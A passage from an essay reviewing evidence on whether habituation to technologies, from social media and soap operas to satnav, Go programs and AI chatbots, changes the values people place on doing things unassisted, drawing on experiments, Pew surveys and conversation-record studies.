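minutes, which comes to 48 when *m* is about 0.54. The estimate depends on the assumptions of the model, and the sample was not typical of US adults. The researchers recruited people through Facebook and Instagram early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and guided them through setting limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted. About half the time that the limits saved on the six apps went to other apps.

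Still, the limits reveal that people can keep a habit they disapprove of, which a record of use would not show. More than half the participants said they used their phones too much, and only 0.5% said too little. In Frankfurt's terms, many of them had a desire to scroll that they did not endorse, even after acting on it thousands of times. This counts against the simplest version of the drift hypothesis, in which people come to approve of whatever they do repeatedly.

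Participants' standards may still have changed. They averaged 333 minutes a day on their phones in total, and those who wanted to cut down wanted a 34% reduction on average. For someone with average use, that would leave about three hours and forty minutes a day, which many people in 2005 would have thought far too much. We can't tell whether these participants would have agreed, because nobody surveyed them in 2005.

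Knowing about the habit also did little to change behaviour. Participants predicted quite accurately how much the bonus would still reduce their use after it ended. A person who acted on that knowledge would have cut down before the payments began, to make the paid weeks easier, as smokers do before a tax rise. The bonus group's early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for such a person. Most of it also came in the first half of the waiting period, although cutting down just before the payments would have helped more. So warning the letter-writer that each AI draft will make the next one easier to accept might not change what she does, even if she believes the warning.

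Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, and they reported slightly higher wellbeing. Once they were free to return, they used Facebook less than the control group did. They also asked for less money to stay off it for another four weeks.

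The price people put on Facebook measures a preference, and it could have fallen after four weeks away for two reasons. The break may have weakened their habit, or they may have learned that they missed Facebook less than they expected. If the second explanation is right, heavy users overestimate how much they need what they are used to. A contented user of an AI assistant might make the same mistake, and she could find out by going without it for a month.

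Some of this probably carries over to AI, especially to chatbots that people talk to every day. Companies can also design products to be habit-forming. In March 2026, the decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms (Brookings, 2026). But people regret using social media partly because they notice the time it takes. An assistant that drafts a letter saves its user time, so she has no lost hours to regret. Facebook users may also stay because their friends are there, but she could stop using the assistant without losing touch with anyone.

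Researchers could adapt the limits to AI by letting people block its drafts of personal letters, with any change taking effect the next day, and tracking who sets the block and keeps it. Someone who keeps it for a year would seem to value writing her own letters, even if she can't resist a draft when one is available. Someone who never sets it might have stopped caring about writing them herself, or might trust herself to do so without a block.

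### Television and family life

Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960 and just over two in 2000, although the government had no policy of reducing births. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, tested whether television contributed to the decline. The Globo network made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, or *novelas*. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under in 115 *novelas*, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

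Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, so researchers could compare areas with and without it. In areas with the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 6% lower, similar to the difference associated with two more years of schooling. The effect was largest among women aged 35 to 44 and absent among those under 25, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later.

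Births in an area fell only after Globo's signal arrived, and governments had often granted broadcasting licences as political favours. Both facts make it less likely that Globo simply went first to places where families were already shrinking. The content of the programmes also seems to have mattered. A rival network, which showed mostly imported programmes that Brazilians didn't find true to their own lives, had no significant effect on births. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's programmes, and the effect on births was stronger among women close in age to the heroines.

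This evidence concerns behaviour, because the Brazilian census did not ask about attitudes. A woman who stopped at two children might have come to think a small family was better, or might always have wanted one and now felt able to say so.

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied attitudes using a survey of 180 Indian villages, 21 of which got cable television during the survey. After cable arrived, women found it less acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and reported more autonomy. Jensen and Oster report that some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education. The changes also brought rural attitudes much closer to urban ones.

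These attitudes are closer to values than anything Allcott and colleagues measured, but the evidence is weaker than it first looks. In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results, but found no effect on women without education, who made up just over half the sample. They also found that one survey question asked whether a man might beat his wife for misusing household money, while the original paper had described it as asking about a wife whose family had not given the expected jewellery or money. Without that question, the effect on attitudes to violence was smaller and only marginally significant. When they counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, they found no effect. The result for autonomy held up on the original measure. But because so few villages gained cable, Iversen and Palmer-Jones think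 that even statistically significant results could be false positives.

If the attitudes did change, the viewers may have had reasons. A woman who sees others travel without asking permission learns that it is possible to live like that, and she can ask herself why she doesn't. Or she may have watched such scenes every evening until they looked ordinary. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and for many readers the difference won't matter much. They would be glad that a woman no longer thinks it acceptable for her husband to beat her, even if she never reasoned about it. The man whose contempt for his neighbours faded is a similar case. So a critic of AI who appeals to the power of exposure still has to show that the view exposure weakens was worth keeping.

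The Brazilian findings suggest that the content of a new medium matters, and that having it in the house isn't enough to change people. In the ChatGPT trial, too, impersonal conversations barely changed people's preferences. But television shows viewers other people's lives, whereas an assistant that drafts a condolence letter mostly does something the user would otherwise have done herself. She may come to care less about writing because she does less of it, and studies of soap operas offer little evidence about that. Their method is also hard to apply to AI. Globo's signal spread slowly from one area to the next, but anyone with a phone and a connection could try ChatGPT within days of its release, so researchers have no comparable group of places that got it later.

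### A view on a screen

Peter Kahn, the psychologist who described environmental generational amnesia, also tested whether a screen could replace a window. In *A Plasma Display Window?* (2008), Kahn, Friedman and colleagues put 90 people in an office with a glass window overlooking a natural scene, a large screen showing live video of nearly the same scene, or a blank wall. Participants did small tasks, such as proofreading. The instructions before each task raised their heart rates slightly, and the researchers measured how quickly their heart rates fell again.

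Heart rates fell faster with the window than with the wall, but no faster with the screen than with the wall. The longer people looked out of the window, the faster their heart rates tended to fall, but looking at the screen for longer made no difference.

The study's design leaves some doubt about why the window did more than the screen. According to The Center for Health Design (2015), the researchers could not assign people fully at random because the screen was hard to install and remove, so they ran all the screen sessions in the first five weeks and all the window sessions in the next five. Only the window let in daylight, which may have a calming effect of its own. The image on the screen also stayed flat when people moved their heads, so a better display might do more.

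A second study seems to conflict with the first. Kahn's team put screens showing natural scenes in windowless offices and removed them after six weeks. In an interview in *Through a window, darkly…* (George, 2011), Kahn said that every participant wanted the screen back. The office workers may have got something from the screens that the heart-rate test didn't detect. They were also comparing a screen with no view, so wanting it back doesn't show that they had stopped caring about real windows. To test that, someone would have had to offer them a desk by a window and see whether they wanted it less than they had six weeks earlier.

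Kahn concludes that a technological version of nature is usually better than none but not as good as the real thing. He accepts that people will adapt to it, but points out that people also adapt to prison, and that adapting is different from doing well. He worries that people will come to mistake "good enough" for "good". He illustrates this with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live underground and a mother is satisfied with seeing her son on a screen, while he longs to see her in person.

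This worry also applies to AI. For someone with nobody to talk to, a chatbot is like the screen in a windowless office, but the letter-writer who has always rung her sister after a bad day is like someone whose office already has a window. If a month of confiding in a chatbot makes her less inclined to ring, it matters whether she has found something better or has got used to something good enough.

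But Kahn could check people's preferences against their heart rates. If participants had told him that the screen was as restful as the window, their heart rates would have given him reason to doubt them. Researchers might find similar measures for confiding, such as loneliness a year later. They may have no way to measure the worth of writing one's own letter, because many people who value it don't think its worth lies in any effect on their health.

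### Finding the way

Satellite navigation resembles an AI assistant more than television or social media does. It does a task that people used to do themselves, usually does it well, and leaves them free to think about something else. People who follow turn-by-turn directions tend to learn less about a route than people who find their own way, so the loss of skill is fairly clear. There has been far less research on whether drivers now place less value on finding their own way.

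Allcott and colleagues' survey provides a small clue. It asked people how much they would ideally change their use of different kinds of app. On average, they wanted to use Facebook 22% less but did not want to change how much they used maps. People who want to cut back on one phone habit therefore seem quite content with another, though we would expect this whether their preferences had drifted or been sensibly revised.

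Ordinary drivers may have lost little they valued when they let devices navigate for them. Few people ever thought finding their own way to the dentist was worthwhile in itself, so they gave up a chore and perhaps a skill. Boyd's orienteers do think finding the way is worthwhile, and they still use a map and compass although a phone could guide them. People who valued navigating for themselves seem to have kept doing it, at least in their sport.

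Orienteers can drive to the forest by satellite navigation and switch it off at the start, which suggests that people can hand over most of a task and protect the part they care about. They can do this because the drive and the course are separate. This is harder with a condolence letter, where the chore and the worthwhile part happen together and using a full AI draft may replace both. The family may also care a great deal about how the letter was written, whereas nobody at the dentist's cares how a patient found the building.

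### Chess and Go after the machines won

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. A phone can now play better than any human. Yet computer tournaments have a tiny following compared with human events, even though the chess in them is stronger. Millions of people still play one another online, and a player who secretly consults a computer is cheating. This suggests that people value human chess for more than the quality of the moves.

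Chess is probably the best example of people continuing to value something unassisted after a machine surpassed them. A chess player wants to beat an opponent by her own thinking, and watching two people try to do that is interesting even when both make mistakes a computer would avoid. The computer's superiority gives nobody a reason to stop caring, because people never valued chess only for the quality of the moves.

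People can continue to value unassisted play even after AI changes the experience of playing, as happened in Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Professionals still compete without help, but they now prepare with AI programs and often play opening moves learned from them. Being the best human player was apparently enough for spectators but not for Lee. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He later said that he had stopped enjoying the game.

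In *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes external changes in a value, when people rank it higher or lower against other values, from internal changes, when they come to understand it differently. Unaided play doesn't seem to have dropped in rank among Go players, since the rules protect it as firmly as ever. But "unaided" now means that nobody helps during the game, even if the player learned her first thirty moves from a machine. Professionals surveyed on how much unaided play matters to them could give the same answer as in 2015, and the survey would not detect this change.

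Something similar could happen to letters. The letter-writer might insist as firmly as ever on writing her own letters, but count a letter as her own if she typed it herself after reading four AI drafts. Whether this is a loss depends on what she did with the drafts. Similarly, a Go player may understand a move she learned from a program or merely repeat it.

Games are too encouraging a comparison for activities such as writing condolence letters. Chess has rules against help, officials who enforce them, and opponents with reason to complain. These protect unaided play even when players are tempted to get help. No rule forbids drafting a letter with AI, and the family usually can't tell. Chess players also choose to spend their time on chess, while most people write condolence letters because someone has died. People may keep valuing unassisted experience where they share a practice built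 around it, as chess players and orienteers do, and stop valuing it where each person has to resist help alone, even when tired.

### Privacy, lost or traded away

People disagree most about what happened to privacy. Some think that surveillance and convenient online services have made it almost obsolete as a value, since most people give it up when they have to choose. Danaher presents both this view and the opposite one, that privacy has become more precious because it is under pressure. The same behaviour can fit either view. A man who lets a weather app track his location may not care who knows where he is, or he may care but want the forecast more.

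In the second case, the man values privacy as much as before, but technology has made it harder to act on that value. When forecasts came on the radio, he could keep his movements private without giving anything up, but now he has to forgo a useful app. In Danaher's terms, technology can make a value harder to achieve or lower that value's rank, and an observer who sees only the man's choices can't tell which has happened.

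One way to find out is to make the choice easy. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Refusing took one tap, and by most estimates the majority of users refused. Like the limits in the social media experiment, this suggests that many people had gone along for years with something they did not want. It doesn't show that they value privacy as much as people did in 1990, because someone who cares only slightly will still refuse when it takes one tap.

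A third possibility is that people have given up. Someone who believes that companies will get her data whatever she does may stop trying to protect it, even though she values privacy as much as before. She may later decide that privacy matters less because she thinks she can't have it, and tell herself that she has nothing to hide. Asking whether she would want more privacy if she could really have it might show which has happened, provided she believed the offer.

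The distinction between a value lost and a value traded away also applies to a letter-writer who always accepts an AI draft, but it is harder to make writing the letter herself an easy alternative. Apple could let people refuse tracking with a single tap, but nobody can do the same for writing a letter, because for her the effort is part of what makes it worth sending. A researcher could at best give her a free day and see what she does with it.

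Resignation is less likely in her case, because no company can stop her from writing by hand. But she might still give up writing if families came to assume that AI had drafted every letter, even though she still cared just as much about what people used to learn from hers.

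## Surveys over time and records of real use

If habituation to AI is reducing the value a population places on unassisted experience, people's answers to the same survey question should change as AI spreads. Researchers have had only a few years to look for this change, since hardly anyone had used a chatbot before the end of 2022. But in those years ChatGPT launched and grew to more than 800 million weekly users. Conversations and online posts from the same period also show what some of those users were doing.

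### Concern rose early and then levelled off

The Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation, has been asking US adults since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
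| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The question was worded differently in 2021, but that doesn't affect the largest change, which came between the second and third surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so few people can have formed much of a habit of using it by the following summer. News coverage and first impressions probably explain the jump better than regular use does. Since then, the share of people who are mainly concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%. The latest survey had 3,488 respondents, according to the Pew Research Center, and chance alone could produce differences of a point or two between samples of about that size.

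Concern about AI hasn't started to fall, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the drift hypothesis, that people get used to AI as they get used to trains passing the house. But the survey question asks about *increased* use, and people may judge the increase from the current level. A man who was uneasy about AI-drafted emails in 2023 might take them for granted by 2026 but be uneasy about AI-drafted eulogies. He would give the same answer both times, even though he would no longer mind the emails. His baseline would have moved, like the fisheries scientists'. A survey could detect this only by asking every year about one fixed practice, such as having AI write a sympathy letter.

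People who say they are concerned about AI can also have any aspect of it in mind. In June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. If worry about jobs grew while unease about handing over personal tasks faded, the overall level of concern could stay the same.

Two other questions are closer to unassisted experience. In June 2025, about half of US adults told the Pew Research Center that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. 53% expected it to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected it to make them better, according to Pew figures reprinted in HispanicAd's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). But these are predictions about people in general, and someone might expect creative thinking to decline without minding very much. If the 53% fell in later surveys, people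 might have come to care less about creativity, or AI might have done less damage than they expected.

Baumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Switzerland before and after ChatGPT's release about using AI in important decisions. Acceptance of AI fell, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose. If people had come to place less value on human judgment, we would expect the opposite. But the survey asked about important decisions, and someone who insists that a human decide her insurance claim may still let AI write all her letters.

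### Why a national trend can't show drift

A national figure can stay the same between two surveys even when many people change their minds. If 52% were mainly concerned about AI in both 2023 and 2026, there may have been no change at all, or a fifth of the population may have become concerned while another fifth stopped being concerned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports rising concern in the youngest age group, although the national figure has barely changed since 2023.

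Everyone in the 2026 survey belonged to a standing panel whose members answer many of Pew's surveys. Researchers should therefore be able to compare some people's answers from year to year and see who stopped being concerned, but the published trend gives only the total for each year.

A trend that did move would still be hard to interpret, because three things change between surveys. People get older (an age effect), everyone lives through the same events (a period effect), and younger generations replace older ones (a cohort effect). Suppose a survey asks how much it matters to write personal letters oneself, on a scale from 1 to 7, and gets these average scores:

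| Year of survey | People aged 30 | People aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 | 6 |
| 2036 | 4 | 5 |

At both 30 and 40, people in 2036 care a point less than people of the same age did in 2026. A critic of AI might say that ten years of AI lowered everyone's score by a point, and that people normally gain a point per decade as they age. A sceptic could answer that nobody changed, and that people born a decade later start out caring a point less. Both explanations fit the people born in 1996, who score 5 in both surveys. Their views may never have changed, or the point they gained with age may have offset the point they lost to AI.

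More surveys of the same kind wouldn't settle the argument. Write *A* for a person's age, *P* for the year of the survey and *C* for the year of birth, and suppose that, apart from a constant, the score is

*aA* + *pP* + *cC*

where *a*, *p* and *c* are the sizes of the three effects. Age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth, so *A* − *P* + *C* is always zero. Anyone can therefore add some number *k* to *a*, subtract it from *p* and add it to *c*, and the predicted scores stay exactly the same:

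(*a* + *k*)*A* + (*p* − *k*)*P* + (*c* + *k*)*C* = *aA* + *pP* + *cC*

The data fit equally well no matter how much of the trend is attributed to the years people spent with AI. Following the same individuals doesn't remove this problem, because each of them also grows older over those years. Researchers need further information, such as a comparison between people of the same age who took up AI at different times.

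A cohort effect, as with the letter-writer's granddaughter, wouldn't be drift in any individual. A period effect could be drift, but it could equally be many people changing their minds for good reasons.

### Worrying about AI and using it anyway

Many people are concerned about AI, and more and more of them use it. This is consistent, and one explanation is that they have thought about the technology. A teacher who uses a chatbot to plan lessons learns how easily it produces an essay and becomes more worried about her pupils, so her concern comes partly from her use.

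The other explanation is that people still hold the value but no longer act on it, like the phone users who set limits on apps they couldn't otherwise resist. In her first winter with the assistant, the letter-writer would have told a pollster that she was concerned about AI, then gone home and asked the assistant for a draft. Over time, she might come to say she is concerned mainly because she thinks a decent person would say so.

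We can't distinguish these explanations using national totals, but data on what concerned people use AI for would help. Those who have thought about their use would probably be selective, perhaps accepting help with a spreadsheet but refusing it for a letter to a widow. If their values no longer guide what they do, they would probably use AI for such letters about as often as people who aren't concerned.

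Most Americans seem to keep some parts of their lives away from AI, or at least haven't involved it yet. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer for companionship. Some of the rest may have decided that they should confide in friends instead, while others may never have thought of telling a chatbot anything personal and so have no settled objection to starting.

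Many experts expect people to accept AI rather than resist it. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked hundreds of them how people might embrace, resist or struggle with AI, and *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience* collects 15 of the replies. The futurist Jamais Cascio predicts that what is distressing "can quickly become the familiar and the banal". Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company that provides software for clinical research, expects people to stop valuing getting ahead by their own efforts, and says future generations may accept being displaced by AI. The writer Maggie Jackson also fears complacency, but she notes that universities are returning to oral and handwritten exams, and thinks people tend to become more deliberate some years after a technology arrives. These are opinions, given in answer to a question that asked specifically about vulnerabilities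 and coping. Cascio's prediction is about individuals getting used to things, while part of Day's is about future generations, so testing them would require different evidence.

### The same people a year later

One small study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), did survey the same people again. It followed up the five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, which compared daily chatbot conversations with people's normal use of AI. A year after the experiment, 114 of the original 149 participants responded.

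| Average score (possible range) | June 2024, before the experiment | August 2024, after it | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5–20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |
| Motivation to use AI (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |

Over the whole period, people became somewhat more dependent on AI on average, while their positive and negative attitudes toward it both weakened. The fall in negative attitudes is consistent with fading unease. The fall in positive attitudes could be novelty wearing off, and together with rising dependence it resembles wanting something more while liking it less. But these averages don't show that the same people became more dependent and came to like AI less, and only 41% became more dependent.

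National concern hardly changed over roughly the same year, but the comparison is too loose to show that using AI reduces unease and that non-users keep the national figure up. The questions differed, the participants had volunteered for a study about AI, and the chatbots changed during the year. The people who dropped out were also younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and more often had a mental-health condition.

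A year after the five weeks of assigned conversation, the two original groups didn't differ reliably in attitudes, dependence, loneliness or how connected they felt to other people. This is mildly reassuring, but with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could easily miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

Suh and colleagues mainly studied problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. They measured it with ten statements, one of which comes unusually close to measuring the value of unassisted experience: "I have lost interest in previously enjoyable activities due to using AI conversational agents." A person who agreed with it would at least have noticed a change. But the score averages all ten statements, including ones about lost sleep and hiding one's use from family, so it is a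 poor measure of any one of them. The average score was low, at 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

People who had been more motivated to use AI in August 2024 reported more problematic use a year later, even if their motives were practical, such as learning or finding information. Using AI to manage feelings or get over difficulties accounted for most of this link, and frequency of use accounted for much less. Suh and colleagues warn of a "drift toward emotional use", a possible change in what people use AI for. The study can't confirm even this change in behaviour, because it measured emotional use only once, in the same survey as problematic use. Some participants may have been confiding in chatbots from the start.

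### What people ask Claude to judge

Conversation records don't depend on people describing their own habits accurately. The largest such study is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude) and two other institutions. It analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest.

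The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might leave a user less able to run her own life. She might come to believe something false, make an inauthentic value judgement (one not true to her own values), or act against her values. In their example of an inauthentic judgement, someone who cares about a forest comes to think, under pressure she isn't aware of, that economic needs should override protecting it.

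A transcript seldom shows what a person's values were beforehand, so the researchers mostly rated *potential*. For value judgements, they rated how far the user hands moral questions over to the AI. In mild cases, the user occasionally asks for its opinion. In moderate cases, she regularly has it decide what is right, or whether she is a good person. In severe cases, she systematically relies on it for moral judgement. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 70 conversations are mild cases, 1 in 210 are moderate and 1 in 2,100 are severe.

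These are rough estimates. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, including "none". A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. The sample also covers only one company's chatbot, Claude, which people use heavily for programming. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those about software.

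The users in these conversations asked "am I wrong?" or whether a partner was manipulative, and then accepted the verdict, mostly without being pushed. So the records show people giving up some of their independence of judgement, but not that they value it any less. A woman who asks Claude whether she was unfair to her brother may have stopped caring about working it out herself, or she may care so much about being fair that she wants a second opinion.

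The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, but in the December sample they found no user who had actually made an inauthentic value judgement. This is only weak reassurance, because the search relied on users recognising the problem in the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. It would miss someone whose values had changed for good and who was content with the change.

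It did find people who regretted what they had *done*. About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Typically, Claude had drafted or coached a message that the user then sent to a relative, a former partner or someone they were attracted to. Some of these users said "it wasn't me". They seem to have kept the value they acted against, much like the letter-writer when she was still ashamed of her first AI drafts. But many of the messages had ended in a quarrel or a rejection, so we can't tell how many senders would have minded Claude's help if the reply had been kind.

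Users' ratings are consistent with this. Among conversations rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. People therefore tend to be pleased when they let the AI make a judgement or write a message for them, and displeased only if they later see something wrong with it.

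The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. More frequent discussion of riskier topics doesn't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more comfortable asking Claude for advice as they got used to it, which would be a kind of habituation. Alternatively, different people may have been giving the ratings. Complaints about basic mistakes would also have declined as models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total. The study looked at each conversation separately, so, like a national survey that questions different people each year, it can't show whether any particular user changed.

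A study that linked one user's conversations over two years, with her permission, would show whether she had stopped correcting drafts or adding her own memories to them, but researchers would still have to ask her why.

### Companions found by accident

The Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has more than 27,000 members. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used AI models to sort 1,506 of its most popular posts by theme. They conclude that AI companionship tends to grow out of practical use rather than a search for a companion. Williams, reporting on the study for MIT Technology Review, gives the example of someone who asks for help with an art project and ends up with an AI boyfriend.

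This looks like drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. It also makes it more plausible that the shift towards AI that Shi and colleagues found after a month of personal conversations happens outside experiments. But the posts don't establish that most members came to their companions by accident. Popular posts reflect what other members liked, and they overrepresent members who post often and leave out those who never post. People who tried an AI companion and lost interest also have little reason to be in the community. The sorting was uncertain too, since a second AI model's labels agreed only moderately with the first's.

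The most striking posts in such forums are a poor guide to what people usually discuss there. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities. Although its search terms favoured talk of relationships and attachment, only 45% of the posts concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot. A third of those contained no emotional language from the writer, compared with 85% of the posts about bots in general.

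The accidental start of a relationship doesn't settle whether a person's values drifted. Many married couples met because they happened to share an office, and nobody thinks this makes their attachment less their own. What happened afterwards matters more. One member wrote that after five months her chatbot, Kasper, had proposed, and that she had sent him photographs of rings to choose from. She had evidently stopped treating the relationship as a side effect of something else. She was also following a traditional custom, so she may value courtship and commitment as much as she ever did. Her view of whether the other party has to be a person may have changed, but she doesn't say in the post what she thought about that six months earlier.
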